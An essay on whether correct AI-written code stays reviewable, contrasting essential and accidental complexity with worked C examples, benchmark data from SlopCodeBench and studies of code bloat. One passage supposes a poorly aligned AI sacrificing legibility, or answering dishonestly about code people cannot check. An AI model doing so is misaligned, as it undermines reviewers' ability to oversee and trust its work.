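# Essential and accidental complexity in AI-written code: can correct code from strong models stay reviewable?

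## Two kinds of complexity, and what it takes to review code

In code review, another programmer reads a change to a program before the change goes in. AI models now write many such changes, and their code often passes every test a project has, but the reviewer may still be unable to tell whether it is right. The difficulty may be accidental complexity, which comes from the way someone wrote a solution or from the machine it runs on, and which another correct solution could lack. Or it may be essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself and remains in every correct solution. Developers can remove accidental complexity without losing anything, but if the complexity is essential, a demand for readable code rules out some correct solutions.

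Passing tests is not enough, because a test shows only how a program behaves on inputs that somebody thought to try. *Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006), an essay on why large programs are hard to understand, concludes that reasoning about the code matters far more than testing. Reviewers seem to agree when an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 55.2% named their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. These are self-reports, and reviewers may reason through the code less well than they think. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand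 it first, or the change fails. But someone reviewing an AI's change that already passes its tests faces no such check, and can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it.

### Essence and accident

The distinction goes back to Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986), in which he set out to explain why software was not getting cheaper the way hardware was. Brooks took the terms "essence" and "accident" from Aristotle. The essence of a program is "a construct of interlocking concepts": data, the relationships among data items, algorithms, and function calls. It stays the same whichever programming language expresses it. Accidents are difficulties that go with producing software today but are not inherent in it. The blog essay *Let's talk about LLMs* gives memory management as the classic example. Some languages make the programmer allocate and release memory by hand, while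 others do it automatically, so the manual work is not part of the problem the program solves.

Brooks gave the essence of software four properties. *Complexity*, in his sense, arises because no two parts of a program are alike, since programmers merge similar parts into one subroutine. A bigger program therefore has more different parts, and the difficulty grows faster than the size. *Conformity* is the need to fit interfaces and institutions that other people designed, often arbitrarily. *Changeability* is the constant pressure to alter a program, because users find new uses for it and because it outlives the machines it first ran on. *Invisibility* is the lack of a natural picture of software. A client can see from a floor plan that a room has no door, but a program has several overlapping graphs (flow of control, flow of data, dependencies) and no single drawing that would make an omission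 obvious. Invisibility and conformity affect a reviewer most directly. The reviewer has no plan to look at and can't assume that an odd-looking line is a mistake, because some outside system may require it.

Brooks then asked how much could be gained by removing accidental work alone. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all the effort, removing all of it makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Productivity doubles if *a* is one half, but a tenfold gain needs *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks believed the share was far smaller, because high-level languages and other past advances had already removed the worst accidental difficulties. *Let's talk about LLMs* applied the same calculation to AI coding tools in April 2026 and expressed doubt that removing all the remaining accidental work would even double productivity in many mature fields.

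The argument limits only the gains from tools that remove accidental work. A model that also takes over part of the design is doing essential work, and the argument doesn't limit the gains from that. The same arithmetic applies to reading code. If reviewers spend a third of their time on needless code, removing all of it makes review at most one and a half times as fast.

How Brooks classifies work done for speed matters a good deal for AI-written code. His abstract lists mapping programs onto machine language "within space and speed constraints" among the accidental tasks. A function that is opaque because someone tuned it to run fast is therefore accidentally complex, even if the customer insists on the speed. But Brooks also counts algorithms as part of the essence, and speed often comes from a cleverer algorithm rather than a closer fit to the machine. His lists put the complexity of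 such a program in both categories.

### A stricter definition

Moseley and Marks kept Brooks's terms but redefined them. They call complexity essential only if it belongs to the problem the users themselves want solved, and accidental otherwise. They imagine a team with perfect tools and no worries about performance. If that team could satisfy its users without dealing with some piece of complexity, the piece is accidental. Anything the users have never heard of, such as a loop counter, cannot be essential.

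This leads them to disagree with Brooks about how much complexity can be removed. Brooks calls complexity an essential property of software. Moseley and Marks answer that simple software exists, and that most of the complexity in large systems is not essential. Much of the disagreement comes from how they classify the parts of a program. Brooks counts algorithms as essential. Moseley and Marks follow Robert Kowalski, co-inventor of the programming language Prolog, in splitting an algorithm into logic (what must be true of the answer) and control (the order in which things happen), and they treat control as wholly accidental. They also treat most state (stored values that change as the program runs) as accidental. Data that a user typed in and may need again is essential, but a cache, or anything else the program could recompute, is accidental. Brooks considers having to work with an awkward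 existing interface essential, since no redesign of the new software removes it. On Moseley and Marks's account, as Kleppmann (2012) restates it in *The complexity of user experience*, code that exists to make legacy components work is accidental.

They agree with Brooks's abstract about speed. They class code that exists for performance as accidental, though it may be required, and advise keeping it separate so that the system would still give correct answers without it, only more slowly. Not everyone accepts this classification. Teodorescu (2022), in *Performance Considered Essential*, holds that performance is the most important thing of all. Kleppmann questions what counts as a user requirement, giving the example of a shop that writes a lot of code so that its confirmation emails read as good prose in every circumstance, although the orders would go out just as well without it. The programmer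 Dan Luu disputes the distinction between essential and accidental complexity itself.

Some of the accidental complexity a reviewer sees can't be removed without loss. Bloat can be, but code that is hard to read because it must be fast is also accidental by either definition, and making it readable would sacrifice speed the user needs.

### Reviewable code, and a number that stands in for it

Legibility is how reliably and quickly people can tell from an output whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought the term into AI research with *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study of models solving school mathematics problems. They call reasoning legible when it is "clear and easy to check", and they measured this by how accurately people judged solutions under time pressure. They found that training models for legibility made them somewhat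 less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. They note that legibility in code has several aspects, including being able to trace what the program does, find its bugs and summarise its purpose.

Code is reviewable when a competent reader would find its errors in the time available. This depends on the reader and the time as well as the code, so the same function can be reviewable in an afternoon but not in five minutes. Code that is pleasant to read isn't necessarily reviewable, because it can still contain errors that reviewers miss.

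Watching people hunt for errors is slow and expensive, so researchers often count something in the code instead. One common measure is cyclomatic complexity. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) introduced it as a way to decide when code had grown too big to test. The function is drawn as a graph in which each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to another. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the cyclomatic complexity is *e* − *n* + 2, which is the number of independent paths through the function. In practice, it equals the number of decisions plus one, where a condition such as "A and B" counts as two decisions.

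McCabe's complaint was that programmers limited their modules by length. Fifty lines made up of 25 successive if-statements look modest, but they allow 33.5 million different routes through the code; their cyclomatic complexity is 26. He proposed an upper limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", and excused long lists of separate cases. Adding statements that contain no decision leaves the number unchanged. (McCabe also defined something called essential complexity. It has nothing to do with Brooks: as SciTools' *McCabe*, a manual page for a code-analysis tool, explains, it counts only the badly structured part of a function's control flow.)

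### One function written three ways

The rule for leap years is a convenient example. A year is a leap year if it is a multiple of 4, except that a multiple of 100 must also be a multiple of 400. Here is a plain version in the language C, where `year % 4` is the remainder from dividing the year by 4.

```c
bool leap_plain(uint32_t year) {
    if (year % 4 != 0) return false;
    if (year % 100 != 0) return true;
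    if (year % 400 != 0) return false;
    return true;
}
```

Every line inside the function expresses part of the problem. Three lines each apply one of the rule's tests, and the fourth handles the years left after all three. The three decisions give the function a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Returning the last comparison directly would lower that to 3 without changing what a reader has to know, so even here the number depends slightly on style.

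The bloated version below gives the same answer for every input. The comments mark the seven lines that the plain version does without.

```c
bool leap_bloated(uint32_t year) {
    bool result = false;                 // style: delays the answer
    if (year < 0) return false;          // style: can never happen
    if (year % 4 == 0) {
        if (year % 100 == 0) {
            if (year % 400 == 0) result = true;
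            else result = false;         // style: it is false already
        }                                // style: closes a nested block
        if (year % 100 != 0) result = true;  // style: repeats a test
    }                                    // style: closes a nested block
    if (result == true) return true;     // style: result is the answer
    else return false;
}
```

All seven extra lines come from style, since neither the calendar nor the computer requires them. The code now has six decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 7. None of the lines is hard, but a careful reader has to do the needless work of figuring out that an unsigned number is never negative and that the two tests on 100 cannot both succeed.

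The speed-optimised version comes from Hüffner (2025), in *A leap year check in three instructions*.

```c
bool leap_fast(uint32_t year) {
    return ((year * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976;
}
```

The function has no decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1. It multiplies the year by a constant, keeps 11 of the product's 32 bits, and compares them with another constant. The top two of those bits copy the last two bits of the year, and both are zero only for a multiple of 4. The middle five are all ones for every multiple of 100 (and for some other years, none of which is a multiple of 4). The lowest four are all zero for a multiple of 16, and a multiple of 100 that is also a multiple of 16 is a multiple of 400. The single comparison therefore applies the whole leap-year rule. The problem requires the three tests, while the multiplication, mask and constants come from using the machine's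 32-bit arithmetic, and no part of the line is there for style.

The middle test uses 9175 as an approximation of 9175.04, and the error grows each year until the function wrongly reports the year 102500 as a leap year. Testing every year up to 9999, where the calendars of several major programming languages stop, would not reveal the error. A reviewer with ten minutes probably wouldn't see the limit in those constants either, because Hüffner got them from a solver, a program that searches for values meeting stated conditions. The function ran 3.8 times as fast as the usual version on random years, but about 6% slower when the year was always 2025. Since most software checks the current year, it should use the usual version.

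The three versions have cyclomatic complexities of 7, 4 and 1, so the version that is hardest to check scores as the simplest. The metric is reasonable for detecting one kind of bloat, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone could find the mistake.

Moseley and Marks's advice to keep fast code separate helps here. A programmer can keep the plain function next to the fast one and use a loop to compare their results for every year the program will ever handle. The reviewer then reads the plain function and the loop, and doesn't have to check the constants. This works because there are only about a hundred thousand years to test.

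### Why review fails

Needless complexity makes code review fail by using up the reviewer's attention. This is the easiest failure to fix, since someone can rewrite the code without losing anything, but its harm can go unnoticed. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while a label saying that a human or an AI had written it made no detectable difference.

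Needed complexity confuses people just as much as needless complexity, but rewriting the code to remove it would make the fast leap-year function slow and break a program that conforms to an odd outside rule. Reviewers need other help, such as more time, a good explanation, a slow reference version or a proof. It is also much harder to show that complexity is needed than to show that it is needless. One plainer program that does the same job proves the complexity needless, but proving it needed means ruling out every plainer program that anyone could write, and failing to think of one is weak evidence. McCabe met programmers who often wrote code with a cyclomatic complexity of 40 to 50 and said there was no other way to do it, while colleagues with no formal training in structured programming stayed between 3 and 7, though they were presumably not all solving the same problems.

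Code can also be hard to review because there is too much of it, even when every function is plain. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research found that attention limits review, and that the size of a change, its spread across files and its presentation all affect how many defects reviewers catch. The practitioners they studied often say that AI agents produce code faster than people can review it. Each change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

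The problem of volume overlaps with that of needless complexity, because bloated code gives reviewers more to read. Moseley and Marks add that much code exists only to manage state and control, which they would mostly eliminate. But even clean code can be too much to review. If a model wrote a thousand functions an hour, all as plain as `leap_plain`, reviewers still could not keep up, and no rule about how each function should look would change that.

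## The view that AI code is hard to review because it is needlessly complex

Some working programmers think AI-written code is hard to review mostly because of accidental complexity, and that a better-trained model would have written a shorter program. If they are right, code from strong models can stay reviewable, and the only extra work is removing the unnecessary complexity.

In Entropic Thoughts' post *LLMs and almost good code*, a programmer gives a small example from a routine change of just over 200 lines, written by a frontier model. One 24-line function encoded user text so it was safe to send in an HTTP header. The programmer checked the idea, saw that the tests covered the edge cases, and accepted the code. The project's automatic checks then rejected it because they require the tests to run every statement, and no test ran one of the function's branches. That branch added a leading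 zero to one-digit hexadecimal numbers, but an earlier step had already removed every character that could produce one, so no input could reach it. The programmer's own version used a library function for the encoding and was 15 lines shorter, about 8% of the change.

The programmer now guesses that the best models, on easy tasks, write code that is "maybe 10 % more complicated than necessary", and wonders how much worse it gets on hard ones. By Brooks's arithmetic, removing 8% of a change makes it at most 1.09 times as fast to review, so savings of this size would do little to shorten a review queue. The shorter version encodes some characters that the standard allows it to leave alone, and the programmer admits that the model's code is better in that respect. Still, a competent person had read the function and was about to ship it with a branch that could never run.

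Carson Gross, who created the web library htmx, argues on the project's website that making code easier to write has made it harder to understand, because nobody understands generated code until somebody reads it, and reading code is usually harder than writing it. He rejects the comparison some enthusiasts draw with compilers, whose output programmers don't read either, because a compiler is deterministic, leaves the programmer's source code in place and produces only machine code. He has watched productive human programmers who lacked a "proper fear of complexity" pile up code until every change created as many bugs as it fixed. "LLMs are incapable of fear of complexity, and are prolific coders," he writes. His remedy is a "subtractive, constraining engineer", who takes pride in the code they remove or refuse. He asserts "without proof" that complexity grows at least geometrically with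 the size of a system.

*Complexity is the ceiling*, an essay in The Next Web by an engineer at a legal-research company, calls the model a "tactical programmer". The term comes from the computer scientist John Ousterhout and means someone who gets the current task working and moves on. Such a programmer copies a block of code instead of working out what the two uses have in common. The essay cites an analysis of more than 300,000 AI-authored commits (saved changes to a codebase). Over 15% of them added at least one problem that an automatic checker could detect, and nearly nine in ten of those problems were structural faults that pass the tests. The essay gives no matching figure for human commits, so we can't tell from these numbers whether people would have done better.

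### How training could produce bloat

People who hold this view usually blame the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning for code, the model writes several programs for the same problem and a computer runs the tests on each. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains that the reward is typically binary, so a program earns it only by passing every test. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the successful ones. A ten-line program and a forty-line program that both pass earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the shorter one.

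This is a better explanation of why training leaves bloat in place than of where the bloat comes from. Training may also encourage bloat, since an extra check against an unlikely input might help a program pass its tests and carries no penalty if it doesn't, but that is speculation. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models write opaque code "perhaps because training objectives prioritize passing tests", but doesn't test the idea.

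Training on human preferences could push models toward needless complexity more directly. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, and that the training greatly amplifies even a slight skew. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites a finding that longer responses account for much of the apparent improvement in reward. This evidence concerns answers in general, and Kadam notes that nobody had directly studied the effect on code quality.

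The same gap exists for a length bias in GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method. GRPO compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same problem, and its original form divides the resulting reward or penalty by the answer's length. A long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per word than a short one, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the division favours short ones, so this bias is a weak explanation for bloat in code that passes its tests. Much of a response is also reasoning that the model writes before the program, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code.

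The limited evidence on preferences in coding is mixed. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 AI judges with those of developers who had seen the same pairs of outputs. When people asked for code in a chat, the judges preferred longer explanations and the developers preferred shorter ones. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested the code itself and found that AI judges gave higher scores as researchers inserted more useless functions, although a single one had no clear effect. A company that used AI judges to supply rewards could therefore train a model to pad its programs. Rewards based on developers' preferences seem less likely to have this effect, if developers' taste in code resembles their taste in explanations.

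The habit of writing new code when existing code would work is better established, because researchers have measured it in programs. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on four models 75 tasks in real Python libraries. Each task had five turns, and the agent's code from one turn stayed in place for the next. A reference solution showed which existing functions a programmer could call. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant library code at the start but only 35.4% by the fifth turn. They kept reading almost all of their own earlier functions, but the share of relevant ones they called fell from 83.9% at turn two to 69.1% at turn five. By then, 50.8% of the tasks contained a function whose logic the agent had written again instead of calling it, though pass rates had barely changed.

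Ma and colleagues then varied what they told one of the models about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30.0% of its own relevant functions. Pasting in the complete source code made little difference (29.2%), but a short list of what each function did, with encouragement to reuse them, raised reuse to 67.8%. The model received the list and the encouragement together, so either might have caused the increase. Either way, much of the duplication was avoidable, as the view predicts.

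Reviewers may not object to duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared changes proposed by AI agents and by people, and found that the agents' changes contained more code that did the same thing as other code but was written differently. Human reviewers were still less negative about the agents' changes than about people's. Neither study traces the duplication to anything in training.

### SlopCodeBench: agents that have to live with their own code

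Most coding tests end when the program works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens afterwards by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but none of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. If many parts of the first version assume the files are in Python, the agent has to rewrite a lot of code.

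Orlanski and colleagues score the code in two ways. *Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* gets a "mass" that combines its cyclomatic complexity, CC, with its number of lines of source code, SLOC:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are redundant on their face. A line counts if it duplicates other code or matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, and it counts only once if it does both:

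Verbosity = lines that match a pattern or are duplicates ÷ all lines

Suppose a 200-line program has five functions. One has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. Each of the other four has 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so its mass is 5 × √25 = 25, and the four total 100. Only the largest function is above the limit, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. If 50 lines match a wasteful pattern, 40 are duplicates, and 10 lines are in both groups, verbosity is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.40.

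Splitting the big function into four smaller ones would divide its 19 decisions into groups of 5, 5, 5 and 4. No function would then have a complexity above 6, and erosion would fall to zero, even though every decision would still be there. Erosion therefore measures how code is arranged. A reader may well find the new arrangement easier, but a high erosion score doesn't mean that a program contains unnecessary decisions. Verbosity comes closer to measuring needless code.

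Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models. None solved a whole problem, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In a problem called `forge`, the main function written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity grew from 13 to 92. The program initially used a standard library to read its command-line options, but by the end the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop. The loop had two near-identical branches for each of seven options (for example, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`), although one helper function could have handled all seven.

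Orlanski shows how this happens in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark. An agent running Opus 4.5 was building a simulator for digital circuits. When a checkpoint required some numbers to contain an X, for an unknown value, the agent copied its 65-line function for reading numbers and changed a few lines. Orlanski estimates that one extra parameter would have saved more than 60 lines. The agent also duplicated the class that evaluates circuits. Four checkpoints and more than 4,500 lines later, both number-reading functions were still there.

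For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects written mostly by people. Agent code was 2.3 times as verbose on average (0.44 against 0.19) and 2.0 times as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Popularity made little difference, with hobby projects scoring about the same as major frameworks. Agent code also became more verbose faster, by 0.0144 per checkpoint against 0.0022 between sampled commits in the human projects. The comparison of growth rates is weak, because a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature while a commit may fix a typo.

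#### Asking for cleaner code

If the extra complexity is needless, asking the agent to leave it out should help. Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts. One listed faults to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and abnormal defensive checks. The other told the agent to plan, write the simple solution and then clean it up. With the list of faults, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, which made its code less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise.

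The prompts lowered the starting level, but the rate of decay stayed about the same. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish when the model was given the list of faults. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average. With the list, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, though GPT-5.4 did slightly better than before on each checkpoint's own tests. Reviewers benefit from the cleaner start, but that benefit will fade as the project grows.

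The benefit may also depend on the size of the task. When Kadam asked models for better-quality code in a single request, an automatic checker flagged more problems, while complexity hardly changed. Perhaps a short program has less structure to get wrong. Kadam's review cites a comparison in which models' solutions were shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated.

#### Do newer models write cleaner code?

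Solve rates have risen a little since the spring of 2026. In November 2026, the best result on *SlopCode Bench*, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, was GPT-6 Astra's, which passed every test at 16.3% of checkpoints. The best result was 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) when tests from earlier checkpoints were not counted, and 74.0% (Anthropic's Opus 5.5) on the core tests alone. Successive OpenAI models scored as follows. The first four were given a prompt that only asked them to solve the problem, and the effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

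| Model | Effort | Every test passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

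The results up to GPT-5.5 largely fit the view that the bloat is accidental. The code became much cleaner while the models solved more, so the earlier bloat can't have been necessary for their success. After GPT-5.5, erosion jumped back up. GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the human average, but it still packs its logic into large functions. The leaderboard's verbosity scores need some caution, however, because it lists 83% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern but only 16% as either matching one or being duplicates, and these figures can't both be right.

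In Anthropic's models, by contrast, erosion rose from 0.70 in Opus 4.5 to 0.76 in Opus 4.7, while core passes rose from 57.7% to 65.8%. Opus 5.5 had an erosion score of 0.50 at extra-high effort but 0.70 at medium effort. Because the effort setting can change the same model's score this much, small differences between models mean little, and it would be rash to predict that bloat will disappear as models improve.

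It is also unclear how much erosion matters. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint. The number of lines correlated more strongly with that pass rate (−0.212) and was also a better predictor of the next checkpoint's cost. Nobody asked human reviewers to find bugs in the programs, so the benchmark doesn't show how much harder the eroded ones are to review.

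### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

The agents in SlopCodeBench work alone, but in most real projects people read and edit what the AI writes. He et al. studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users often save with their code, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without such files.

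Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If complexity rises by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, the method attributes the difference to Cursor. This assumes that complexity would have changed at the same rate in both groups without Cursor. He and colleagues could not test that assumption directly, but they found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the adopters started using Cursor.

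After adoption, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and total code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Developers also added lines of code much faster, but only for the first two months. The study measured cognitive complexity, which is related to cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nesting.

Most of the increase in warnings and complexity seems to come from having more code. When He and colleagues used another model to account for each project's size and pace of growth, the effect on warnings vanished and the effect on complexity shrank to 9%. That 9% supports the view most directly, because it suggests that the code was also more tangled.

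The study also found no significant rise in duplicated lines, which doesn't fit well with the copying explanation. But its tool usually reports a duplicate only when about ten statements in a row are identical, so it would miss logic that an agent had repeated in different code. A configuration file also shows only that someone in the project set Cursor up, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Both problems probably make the estimates too low. The models behind these results are now old, and He and colleagues expected later tools to do better.

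### Human code is a baseline, not a minimum

The main objection to this evidence is that it compares AI code with human code, which isn't as simple as it could be. The share of redundant lines is 2.3 times as high in agents' code as in people's, but we can't tell from that ratio how much of an agent's program could be removed.

The accidental complexity in the agents' code could be greater than the gap between their code and human code. Moseley and Marks think most of the complexity in large human-written systems is accidental, and if they are right, an agent that matched the human average would still leave plenty to cut. The accidental complexity could also be smaller than the gap, because the agents and the people wrote different programs. The benchmark's problems are command-line tools and web services whose requirements arrive in stages, while the human projects range from web frameworks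 to scientific libraries, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work.

Not every redundant line is a mistake. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a widely used library of AI models, stands out among the human projects with a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Merging them would lower its verbosity, but someone who wanted to understand one model might then have to trace it through code shared with dozens of others.

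A shorter program that does the same job is better evidence of needless complexity, so the 15 lines cut from the header function matter even though they are few. The copied number-reading function is a similar case. SlopCodeBench's prompts come nearest to a large-scale test of this, and they produced much cleaner programs. But GPT-5.5's programs also failed more tests, so some of the code it left out may have been necessary. To find out how much complexity is needless, researchers have to simplify programs and check whether they still work.

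## The view that some correct programs cannot be understood by reading them

For some hard problems, perhaps nobody can follow any program that does the job well enough. If so, attempts to simplify the code will fail however well the model is trained.

Two OpenAI papers describe this worry. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. They think people could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Kirchner and colleagues give a much smaller example, a sorting routine in which a poorly aligned AI might sacrifice legibility to make the code shorter or faster.

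Burns and colleagues suggest that people could check the million lines by training the model to tell them whether the code follows the instructions, which a model able to write such code should also know. To test the general idea, they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model and compared it with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On language tasks, the weakly trained GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor and the correctly trained version. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. None of these tasks involved reviewing code, so the million-line program is a thought experiment. It also mixes up complexity with volume, so the sorting routine, which fits on a page, is a better example.

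### A sorter whose steps don't explain it

The routine is a *bitonic sorter*, which Kirchner and colleagues adapted slightly from Wikipedia. The computer scientist Ken Batcher published the method in 1968. Its only operation on the data is compare-and-swap, which compares the values at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Here is a version for eight numbers.

```c
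void sort8(int a[8]) {
    for (int k = 2; k <= 8; k *= 2)
        for (int j = k / 2; j > 0; j /= 2)
            for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
                int m = i ^ j;              // flips one bit of i
                bool up = (i & k) == 0;     // tests one bit of i
                if (m > i && (up ? a[i] > a[m] : a[i] < a[m])) {
                    int t = a[i]; a[i] = a[m]; a[m] = t;
                }
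            }
}
```

The loops perform 24 compare-and-swap steps in six rounds of four. The table shows one list going through these steps. Positions are numbered 0 to 7. The first position in each pair receives the smaller value, so "3-2" puts the smaller value in position 3.

| Round | Steps | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5 2 7 1 8 3 6 4 |
| 1 | 0-1, 3-2, 4-5, 7-6 | 2 5 7 1 3 8 6 4 |
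| 2 | 0-2, 1-3, 6-4, 7-5 | 2 1 7 5 6 8 3 4 |
| 3 | 0-1, 2-3, 5-4, 7-6 | 1 2 5 7 8 6 4 3 |
| 4 | 0-4, 1-5, 2-6, 3-7 | 1 2 4 3 8 6 5 7 |
| 5 | 0-2, 1-3, 4-6, 5-7 | 1 2 4 3 5 6 8 7 |
| 6 | 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

Each step is trivial, but none shows why together they sort the list. After round 3, the second half of the list is in descending order, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for a bug and change it. One successful run proves little, because eight different numbers can be arranged in 40,320 orders.

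A computer could try all of them, but fewer tests are enough. By the *zero-one principle*, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. Eight positions allow only 2⁸ = 256 lists of zeros and ones.

To see why the principle holds, suppose the sorter fails on some list and leaves a 7 ahead of a 4. If we replace every number above 4 in the original list with 1 and every other number with 0, then run the sorter again, each step has the same effect as before, except when it compares two equal digits, where swapping makes no difference. The 1 that replaced the 7 therefore ends up ahead of the 0 that replaced the 4. This means a sorter that fails on any list also fails on a list of zeros and ones, so one that passes all 256 tests can't fail on any list.

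The principle applies only if the program chooses which positions to compare without looking at the values. A reviewer can confirm this in a minute by reading `sort8`, because the values appear only in the comparison and the swap. Passing the 256 tests then establishes that the program sorts every input correctly, so code that is hard to read can still be easy to check.

The check becomes impractical for longer lists. Sixteen items need 65,536 tests, far fewer than the 21 trillion possible orders, but 64 items would need more than 10¹⁹ tests. A reviewer of the 64-item sorter therefore needs to know why it works.

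Batcher's method does have an explanation, and the zero-one principle makes it short. The first three rounds sort the first half upwards and the second half downwards. A list of zeros and ones then has all its ones together in the middle, as in 0011 1110. Round 4 compares each digit in the first half with the digit four places later. Afterwards, either the first half is all zeros or the second half is all ones, so no digit in the first half is larger than any digit in the second. In the example, the list becomes 0010 1111. The unfinished half still consists of one block of equal digits between blocks of the other digit. Rounds 5 and 6 repeat this step on pieces half as long each time.

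The bitonic sorter is therefore weaker support for the view than it looks. Someone who reads only the code will probably not work out why it sorts correctly, but a one-paragraph comment could explain it. Its complexity is also accidental unless speed is part of the problem, because a plain sorting routine gives the same answers. The bitonic sorter can run the steps within each round at the same time, which a plain routine usually can't. Supporting the strongest form of the view would require finding a useful program that nobody can explain.

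### Programs that nobody designed

Programs found by automatic search are the obvious candidates for correct code that cannot be understood by reading it. A person who designs a method usually has a reason to expect it to work, but a search only has to find a program that passes its tests.

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes an early example, a program that tried sequences of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that computed the desired function. It tested each candidate on a few inputs, which made the search fast enough to be practical but didn't prove the result correct. One function it was given finds the sign of a number, returning −1, 0 or 1. A programmer would normally write this with two if-statements. The superoptimizer found a sequence of four instructions without any conditional branches. The sequence uses the carry, a bit in which the processor records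 overflow from the last addition or subtraction. In the table, *x* is the number and *r* is where the answer will appear.

| Instruction | *x* negative | *x* zero | *x* positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add *x* to itself | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| Subtract *r* and the carry from *r* | *r* = −1, carry 1 | *r* = 0, carry 0 | *r* = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace *x* with 0 − *x* − carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
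| Add *r* and the carry to *r* | *r* = −1 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 |

The third instruction sets the carry to 1 for every number except zero. It looks pointless because the program never uses the new value of *x*. The trick is baffling until someone writes out the three cases. A modern computer can also test the program on all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers in seconds. Granlund and Kenner (1992) added similar sequences from a superoptimizer to the widely used GNU C compiler.

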